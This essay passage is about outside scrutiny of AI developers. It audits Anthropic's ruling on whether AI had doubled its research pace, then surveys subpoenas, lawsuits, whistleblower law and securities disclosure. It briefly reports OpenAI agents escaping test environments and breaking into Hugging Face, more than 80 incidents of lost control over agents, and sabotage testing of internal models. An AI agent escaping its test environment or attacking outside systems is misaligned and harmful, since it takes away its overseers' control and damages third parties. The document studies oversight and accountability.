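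## A worked case: had AI doubled the pace of research at Anthropic?

To judge some decisions, an auditor must also judge the science behind them. In August 2026, Anthropic ruled that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. The company had to measure AI's effect on that pace, which nobody knows how to do well, and then decide how to treat the remaining doubt.

Outsiders could easily have missed this decision, because it led to no launch or pause. But Anthropic had promised periodic risk reports, and it let METR read material the public could not see.

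### What counts as doubling

AI that speeds up AI research could produce dangerous abilities faster than people can prepare for them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set a threshold for this speedup in terms of effective training compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with the efficiency of the training methods. Anthropic would reach the threshold if it saw or expected one-year growth in the leading model's effective training compute "equivalent to two years of the average rate of progress" between early 2018 and early 2024. The company put that average at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold, in one year.

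In version 3.0, from February 2026, the test was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic added a clearer definition in April and described the change as minor.

The two readings are in fact far apart, as an argument by Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes clear. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so the growth rates of the two add up. Suppose better methods supply a share s of ordinary progress, computing power keeps growing at its old rate, and AI makes methods improve k times as fast. The overall pace, relative to the old one, is then

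(1 − s) + sk

For the pace to double, k must be 1 + 1/s, which is 3 if methods supply half of ordinary progress and 2.5 if they supply two-thirds. This matches Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so adding labour alone has diminishing returns. If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, labour has to grow by a factor of k², or roughly six to nine. On the same assumptions, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up overall progress by only 20% to 30%.

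Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, in time for the August ruling. Cotra summarises its test as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. This baseline is harder to double than the previous one, which was an average rate.

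The consequences of crossing the threshold had changed too. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have needed stronger security than its ASL-3 standard, which is meant to stop thieves other than governments from stealing a model's weights. In its February 2026 risk report, after dropping its promise to pause, the company accepted a milder consequence. It would have to make its risk reports more comprehensive if it became less confident that its model could not automate research. If Karnofsky was right that the threat of a pause puts pressure on rulings about whether a threshold has been crossed, the change should have made an honest ruling easier.

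### Sixteen answers in February

Anthropic's February report rated the risk from automated research as very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Opus 4.6 scored too close to the maximum on most of the company's autonomy tests for the results to be informative. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

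Five of the 16 participants did not at first choose "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been forecasting a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But METR learned from correspondence with the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The correct result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing answer, which Anthropic had counted as a "no".

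Even if all 16 employees had answered "<50%", the survey would not have proved much. That was the lowest option available, so an employee who saw a 45% chance ticked the same box as one who saw none. The result would have been the same if all 16 had put the chance at 45%, which few people would call a very low risk. METR suggested adding an option below 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

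METR also criticised the survey for asking about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", wording that may have nudged people towards playing down the model. Anthropic followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also doubted that employees can judge such things accurately, citing its experience with productivity experiments. In one from 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may not have become better at judging their own speed.

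The objection most relevant to the threshold was that Anthropic had asked about an entry-level researcher's job, which is a poor measure of the pace of research. AI might run every experiment and analyse every result while people still chose the direction of the research. Progress could then be far faster even though AI had not replaced the researchers.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. For a model used only inside the company, there would be no evidence from public use.

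In May, METR (2026) published two versions of the review and recommended the original, which assessed the report as METR had received it. The other version anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so it mentions the miscounted answer only in a footnote and an appendix. Publishing both was right, because someone who read only the corrected version could easily miss Anthropic's mistake.

### Two wordings in August

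By summer there were public signs that research might have sped up. Anthropic disclosed that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, calculated from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagreed. Even if Kwa was right, doubling researchers' output would fall well short of doubling the pace of progress.

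In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that the pace had risen by a factor of 1.97 on one leading indicator. METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing the result as about two rather than below two.

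Anthropic's public sentence matched its best estimate, so it was not false, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. A reader would probably react differently to "1.97, and possibly above 2" than to "not yet". The figure of 1.97 might have interested competitors, but an admission that a doubling was plausible would probably have been little use to them.

METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". These findings are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

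### Eleven weeks inside the company

On the same day, METR released a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had invited METR to conduct it, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

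METR saw internal figures on training compute, headcount and AI use, as well as forecasts for a future model and benchmark scores for unreleased models. It did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic for their scores.

The main measurement used the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. Public models can be dated by their launch, and unreleased models by the day most employees got access to them. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. If the index had been rising by 10 points a year before then, a ratio of 1.9 between the two rates would mean that it had since been rising by 19 points a year.

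| METR's analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the AECI | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement, also using redacted evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been a surprise |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the second row comes partly from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. An ability index has no natural unit like a metre, so how the analyst builds the scale determines whether a gain among hard tasks equals an earlier gain among easy ones. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

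METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The choice of baseline also makes the estimate uncertain. METR compared recent progress with Anthropic's pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy, as Cotra summarises it, refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. The ratio that matters for the threshold is below 1.9 if Anthropic was unusually slow in 2024 and 2025, but it could be higher if AI was already helping by then.

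Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with the Mythos model and no lasting change in pace. Including the recent unreleased models makes that much harder to argue, and raises the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had given in a system card, to 1.9. An evaluator who waited for releases would have missed the most informative data points.

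Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold depends on the test. If the test is the best benchmark estimate, Anthropic was just short, at 1.9. If the threshold counts as crossed unless the company can rule out a doubling, Anthropic had crossed it, because the interval extends well above two. Read loosely as odds, the interval gives roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio is above two.

Whether the threshold has been met also depends on how much of the acceleration is due to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR thought other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If 80% of the extra 0.9 came from AI, then AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. At that share, the total would have to reach 2.25 for AI alone to double the pace. The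 result can therefore depend on whether the policy requires AI to cause the whole doubling or just most of it.

Anthropic's own employees disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another said hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster, which METR treated as very loose evidence. The figure is close to the tenfold gain in labour that Cotra thinks a sustained doubling of the pace would now require, since easy ideas also get used up faster. But the figure could also be that high because employees overestimated their own speed.

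### What Anthropic redacted

For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than it had under its October agreement with METR. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld items included intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

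Anthropic described the redactions as removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The reason is serious, because a detailed account of which methods speed up research would help competitors do the same, which could make the danger worse. But withholding those details would also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, so the company had a motive to redact more than this reason justified. METR recorded the explanation without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

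Readers can still compare the public models' scores and release dates with the trend that METR describes. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) could report how far the estimate moves under other assumptions because METR had published the range. Readers can also compare Anthropic's public wording with its private wording where METR quotes it. But they cannot check the 80% estimate, on which the threshold's second condition depends, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it.

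METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic withdrew that check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed the withdrawal, so readers at least know that this question went unanswered.

METR disclosed its own conflicts of interest as well. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period, received an offer and turned it down, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. Readers cannot tell how much this risk affected the report, but its criticism of the redactions was fairly blunt.

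### The five questions

| Question | From Anthropic | From METR | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it taken? | Yes, in the August report | Confirmed, with the less certain private wording | Nothing important |
| When? | Published on 14 August, about the models of 15 July | Its own estimate, for October | When staff first saw an estimate close to two |
| By whom? | Under its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer rule on the report | Nothing further | Who chose the firmer public wording |
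| On what evidence? | In February, a survey. In August, a brief public conclusion. | The miscounted answer, the 1.97 and the AECI estimates | Most of the strongest evidence, including the basis for the 80% |
| Against what standard? | A doubling of progress, plausibly due to AI | A judgement that the July models had plausibly met it | Whether a plausible doubling counts as crossing |

Anthropic answered the questions about its procedure, and METR supplied most of what outsiders now know about the evidence. On its own, the public version of the August report would have suggested a clearer ruling than the company had made. This is a good reason to let an outsider read the private version of every such report, even when the outsider can't publish all of it.

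METR's review did not appear until twelve weeks after the August report. If Anthropic was working at twice its old pace, it had by then made progress that would once have taken nearly six months, and the models under review were no longer its latest. A developer could shorten the delay by giving the reviewer a draft before publication and publishing the reviewer's opinion alongside the report.

More evidence might not settle the last row of the table. In the first week of November, Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR thought that the July models had plausibly met it already. Cotra, who works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version, concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. They differ partly because a threshold of exactly two is hard to apply to an estimate that could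 be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic could fix this by adding to its policy that a doubling it cannot rule out counts as a doubling. OpenAI had applied that rule to the hacking ability of GPT-5.3-Codex. Under the same rule, the statement in Anthropic's private report that the speedup plausibly exceeded a factor of two would have been enough to cross the threshold in August.

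## Compelling answers from a developer that stays silent

Anthropic invited METR to measure how fast its research was moving, and could still redact most of the strongest evidence. A developer that invites no outside evaluator can keep all of its evidence private, unless an employee talks, an official or judge orders it to answer, or it wants to sell shares to the public.

| Route | Who can start it | What it can reach | Usual time |
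|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower's report | Someone who knows about the decision | Whatever that person has seen | Days |
| State investigation | An attorney general | Documents and written answers, except legally privileged ones | Weeks for a first answer, often more than a year to finish |
| Lawsuit | Anyone with a claim that survives an early challenge | Documents and sworn testimony relevant to the claim | Years |
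| Shareholder's inspection | A shareholder with a credible suspicion of wrongdoing | Mainly board minutes and papers | Months |
| Securities filing | The company, once it wants public investors | Facts that matter to investors | Every quarter, sooner for some events |

### Employees who report a danger

An employee can reveal that the sabotage test has been postponed on the day a manager makes that decision. SB 53 protects some of the employees who might do so. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it covers those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report that the developer has violated SB 53, or that a catastrophic risk from its activities puts the public in specific and substantial danger. A catastrophe here means more than 50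 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.

A developer may not punish these employees for reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. It also may not use a confidentiality agreement to prevent such reports. A large developer must also offer them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Employees who suffer retaliation can ask a court to stop it.

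SB 53 does not protect many of the people who might notice a problem. It doesn't cover a programmer who builds products, because that programmer is not responsible for safety incidents, or the contractors who rated Anthropic's models while the biological safeguards were off, because they are not employees. It also doesn't protect people for telling journalists or outside evaluators. An engineer who tells METR about a quietly cancelled test therefore depends on the company's goodwill, as would anyone who had told Reuters about the hijacked German website.

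Other laws fill some of these gaps. An older California law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the government. A 2016 federal law lets employees and contractors confidentially give trade secrets to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation. But a company that promised to test for sabotage "regularly" may have broken no law by waiting, so an engineer who reported the delay would have little basis for alleging a violation. A promise with a date would give that engineer better protection.

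European law is broader. Since August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff, and in some circumstances people who go to the press, for example if they first told the authorities and nobody acted.

The best-known case at a frontier developer predates SB 53. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and never to mention the promise, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign, although the equity made up most of his family's wealth. Within about a week OpenAI told former staff that it would not take their equity, and it released most of them from the promise. No court or regulator had ordered this. OpenAI probably gave way so quickly because the researchers it needed to hire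 were reading the same news.

### What an attorney general can demand

On 3 August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General and 14 other attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter asking it to preserve 11 categories of records, protect whistleblowers and stop certain hacking tests. This was a mild first step, since they did not ask to see anything. Such a letter is useful mainly because a company that destroys records after receiving it risks sanctions if the matter reaches court.

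Alabama went further on 20 August, when its Attorney General's Office gave OpenAI 25 days to answer the 16 requests in *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026). The office wanted all documents about the break-in at Hugging Face and the tests that led to it, and the name of every employee who had raised a concern about the safety of model testing. OpenAI had to list the author, date and subject of each document it withheld as legally privileged, and the person who compiled the answer had to swear that the company had withheld nothing else. If a relevant document no longer existed, OpenAI had to say who destroyed it and why.

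The oath matters because an employee who swears that the answer is complete while hiding a memo has lied under oath, whereas a company that leaves an incident out of its blog posts may have broken no rule. The weakness is that the company searches its own files. Alabama's officials cannot pick 59 computing jobs at random, as an auditor could, and they cannot collect records of a decision that nobody wrote down.

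California has had the most visible result so far. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and then served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that by then OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. It had disclosed 27 publicly. The two totals may use different definitions, and many of the incidents may have been minor, but outsiders could not have known about the larger number.

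In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that, apart from the number, OpenAI supplied "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Attorney General Bonta calls this obstruction, according to Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*. These are one side's allegations, and one detail seems to conflict with the timeline OpenAI published in August. According to the state, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In the timeline, one of OpenAI's own alerts led staff to the agents. A judge can order OpenAI to produce the alert and the messages that followed it, which would show which version is right.

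An investigation can also last much longer. Bonta's inquiry into OpenAI's restructuring ended with the concessions on safety after a year and a half (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). OpenAI wanted to complete the restructuring, so it had a reason to cooperate that it lacks in this case.

Most of the other suits concern what OpenAI told its customers. On 14 October eight states filed separate but coordinated complaints. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety, with particular attention to children. Only Iowa added a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Texas sued nine days later and named Sam Altman personally. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) reports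 that the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, wants a court-appointed expert to approve new models. That would give an outsider the power to stop a release, which no evaluator has today. Paxton was in a close Senate race at the time (Smalley, 2026). Elected officials choose their targets partly for publicity, so state lawsuits work better for scandals than for dull decisions that nobody has heard of.

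### Documents that a court or a shareholder can obtain

A private lawsuit can uncover more than an official's subpoena, but it takes longer. In American courts, each side can demand documents from the other that are relevant to the claim, as long as the cost is proportionate, and a judge settles disputes over these demands.

Cofone's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* describes a lawsuit that patients' families brought against the insurer UnitedHealth in November 2023. One of the company's subsidiaries used an AI tool to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital, and managers set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predictions. According to the lawsuit, patients who appealed against a refusal won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one in 500 appealed. In March 2026 a federal court ordered the company to hand over internal papers,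 including staff performance records, training materials and documents on how its AI review board worked.

A review board's papers are close to what an outsider would want from a frontier developer. But the order came more than two years into the case, and it gave the documents to the other side's lawyers under conditions. The public may see only what those lawyers later use in open court.

Litigation has already revealed part of how OpenAI made one famous decision. When its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, the directors said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. In October 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had sat on the board, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman before the dismissal. The testimony came almost two years later, and only because a rich rival was willing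 to pay for the case.

Shareholders of a Delaware company can take the quicker route of inspecting its books. They need a proper purpose and some credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing. After the two crashes of the 737 MAX, Boeing's shareholders used this right to obtain more than 44,000 documents. The documents recorded no board committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular discussion of it. In 2021 a judge treated these gaps as evidence that the directors had not been overseeing safety, and allowed the shareholders' claim to proceed. The claim settled for $237.5 million.

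Boeing's directors could not use empty minutes as a defense, which gives developers a reason to keep records. In 2025 Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records, mostly to formal board materials, so an inspection will rarely uncover a manager's decision to put off a test. It could still show whether the board ever asked about testing. Since November 2026, anyone who can afford a share of Anthropic has been able to try to inspect its records this way.

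### What investors learn first

A company that wants public investors must publish a long description of its business and risks and then report every quarter, whether or not anyone outside suspects a problem. Anthropic's filings in the autumn of 2026 contained much that it had not published before. Its AI model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). A filing of 2 November also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

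In its August public risk report, the company wrote that AI had "not yet" doubled the pace of research. In its November filing, it wrote that AI "may imminently meet" that threshold. Research had moved on in between, so both statements could be accurate. But the company's lawyers had a strong reason to prefer the second wording, because investors who buy shares relying on an understated risk can sue for their losses.

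eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* points out that when a company prepares to list its shares, its filings have to disclose any large investigations into it, whether or not the investigators wanted publicity.

Securities law is limited here because it protects investors. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, so a danger to strangers counts only as far as the company might end up paying for it. By that standard, a skipped sabotage test at a company worth over a trillion dollars could easily be immaterial. American regulators have already dealt with the same problem in environmental cases. A listed company generally doesn't have to disclose a damages claim worth less than 10% of its current assets, but it must disclose an environmental case brought by a government if the penalty could reach $300,000, or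 a somewhat higher limit that the company has chosen and published. Regulators could write the same exception for AI safety cases.

### When an omission is misleading

American law mostly punishes companies for what they say. In Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners (2024), investors complained that a company had failed to mention a coming ban on high-sulphur ship fuel, which its storage business relied on. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the main anti-fraud rule for securities covers half-truths, which are true statements that mislead because of what they leave out, but not "pure omissions", where a company says nothing on a subject. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's example of a half-truth was a child who ate a whole cake and told his parents he had dessert.

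A statement of opinion can mislead. In the 2015 Omnicare case, a company had written that it believed its contracts were lawful. The Supreme Court decided that such a sentence can mislead if the company never consulted a lawyer or was ignoring its lawyers' advice, because readers assume that an opinion rests on some reasonable inquiry. A warning can also mislead. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed the data of its social network's users, and did not disclose it. Its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in its next quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. An appeals court ruled in 2021 that investors could sue because Alphabet had described as a possibility something that had already happened. Alphabet later paid $350 million to settle.

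Consumer law works similarly. California courts treat an omission as deceptive if it contradicts something the company said, or if the company had a duty to disclose the fact, for instance because it alone knew of a danger in its product. A regulator may also find silence unfair but not deceptive. The Federal Trade Commission did so in 1984, after International Harvester failed to warn farmers effectively that hot fuel could spurt from its tractors.

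SB 53 follows the same pattern. It bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It punishes silence only where a developer had to publish, send or report something. In these invented examples, a developer has not run its sabotage test for nine months:

| What the developer publishes | What it leaves out | Probable legal position |
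|---|---|---|
| Nothing about sabotage | The late test | Lawful, unless a statute or the developer's own framework required the test or a report |
| "We test our internal models for sabotage." | The late test | Arguably a half-truth |
| "We test our internal models for sabotage every quarter." | The late test | False |
| "We believe our safeguards are adequate." | The head of safety had advised the opposite | A misleading opinion, if readers would have cared |
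| "Our models could attempt sabotage." | One already had, with serious results | A half-truth, as at Alphabet |
| A prospectus for new shares with nothing about sabotage | An attempt that cost it a major customer | Liability even for silence, if the rules required the fact |

In the first three rows, the developer behaved identically, but its legal risk grew as it described its promise more exactly. The October suits have the same effect. The states cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing to safety research, a complaint they could not bring against a rival that had never pledged anything.

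A false statement is also easier to prove than an unlawful silence, because it has a date, a speaker and an audience, and anyone can compare it with what later turns out to be true. To punish silence, a prosecutor has to prove that the company knew the fact and had a duty to reveal it. A cautious lawyer will therefore advise a developer to publish short, vague safety documents. The remedy is to require specific disclosures on specific dates, so that silence is risky too, and to keep the good-faith exception, so that developers aren't punished for honest mistakes in detailed reports.

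The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and fine it for refusing or answering incompletely. The Commission has used a similar power in merger reviews. In 2017, General Electric told the Commission that it was not developing any offshore wind turbine larger than its existing one. The Commission learned from someone else that the company was already offering customers a turbine twice as powerful, and in 2019 it fined General Electric €52 million.

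### What a penalty has to cost

As with an inconvenient promise, a company that cares only about money weighs its gain G from breaking a rule against the penalty F times the chance q that somebody detects and punishes the violation. The penalty deters it only when

qF > G

SB 53 caps the penalty, F, at $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $128,000 a minute, so it took in $1 million roughly every eight minutes.

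| Law | Maximum penalty | Time Anthropic needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 8 minutes, then 23 |
| EU AI Act | 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more | 22 hours to 11 days |

The range of European fines depends on which year's revenue counts. If all four quarters matched the third quarter of 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion, the maximum would be $168 million. If they matched the third quarter of 2026, it would be about $2 billion. A maximum tied to the previous year's revenue rises as the company grows, but it always lags behind when growth is this fast.

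A developer can gain a lot from a violation. If Anthropic skipped a week of tests to release a product a week earlier, and that product added 1% to its revenue, the company would gain about $13 million. A $1 million penalty would not deter it even if the state were certain to find out. If the chance of punishment were one in five, the penalty would have to exceed $65 million to deter it.

Legislators have considered larger penalties. New York's first version of the RAISE Act capped them at $10 million and $30 million. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have tied penalties for the most harmful violations to the cost of the computing used to train the model, starting at up to 10% of that cost. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and later signed SB 53, a narrower law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

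The maximum penalty depends on how the court counts violations. Bonta is suing two defendants under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows up to $2,500 per violation from each. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once, OpenAI would owe at most $400,000. If it counted a million Californians who had read a misleading safety claim, the maximum would be $5 billion. Courts have counted in the second way. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading material about pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 communications. This gives developers another reason to say less, because a court can't count readers of a claim that was never made.

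A developer caught breaking a safety promise could also lose market value. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If the news lowered that by a tenth of one percent, shareholders would lose $1.75 billion, far more than any American fine in the table. Investors may not react that way, and some might welcome a company that skips tests to ship sooner. But the possible loss suggests that a small fine can still be worth imposing for the publicity, and that lawmakers who cannot raise F should try to raise q, as independent audits and protected whistleblowers both do.

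### Why developers resist

Alabama's subpoena shows why a company lawyer might dislike a decision register. Officials asked for the name of everyone who had raised a safety concern and every document about those concerns. A good register would let the company answer in an afternoon, but it would also give the state its best evidence, while a developer with no written objections would have almost nothing to produce.

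Companies respond to this incentive. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to data breaches for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often took charge of the investigation so that its findings would be privileged, and told technical experts to leave recommendations out of their reports or not to write a final report. This made the companies less able to learn from the breach. AI developers could easily do the same after the suits of 2026.

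A legislature could bar plaintiffs from using a register entry as proof of fault if the entry was complete and on time, while still letting regulators read it. American law already gives similar protection to hospitals' internal reviews of medical errors. But an injured person may lose the best evidence for a fair claim, so the law should protect only the staff member's objection and let plaintiffs use the facts of the decision.

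Developers can also argue that handing over files creates a security risk, and the terms of Alabama's subpoena support that argument. The state wanted every network, account and credential involved in the break-in, and all materials relating to an unreleased model. It allowed redactions only for legal privilege and asked for the files on discs or an external hard drive, delivered to an office in Montgomery. Files describing how agents escaped from a test environment would interest criminals and foreign governments, and public bodies are not always secure. In 2025 hackers broke into the US federal courts' filing system, which holds sealed documents.

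The argument justifies care over how officials see the evidence, but not withholding a list of incidents with their dates. Cofone would answer each such objection by asking exactly what a particular disclosure would compromise, and notes that the court in the UnitedHealth case named specific documents, recipients and conditions. In patent cases, experts often read an opponent's source code on a computer with no network connection in a locked room, and an attorney general could send an expert to a developer's office on the same terms.

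### Secrecy on the government's side

Officials also make unannounced decisions. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the US government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the government was in practice licensing models, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

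As of early November, the administration would not release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders know when the department acted against Anthropic's models, but they cannot check the decision against a published standard. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to pass them. But the public also cannot tell whether officials treat competing companies alike, and a developer can cite a federal review that no outsider can examine.

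Anyone can ask for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. An agency is supposed to answer within 20 working days, but a requester who goes to court may wait years. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked in 2011 how much each shop received in food stamps, and lost in the Supreme Court eight years later. The justices ruled that the government may withhold commercial information that a business keeps private and has supplied under an assurance of privacy. This exemption would probably cover a developer's test results but should not cover the government's own standard for judging them, because no company supplied that standard. Officials could still argue that it is classified or part of their internal deliberations.

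In some cases an agency may refuse to confirm that a record exists. Rosenbacke and colleagues would deny developers that option. The Commerce Department could follow the same rule by listing each model it has reviewed, with the date, the responsible official and the outcome, without having to reveal any tests.
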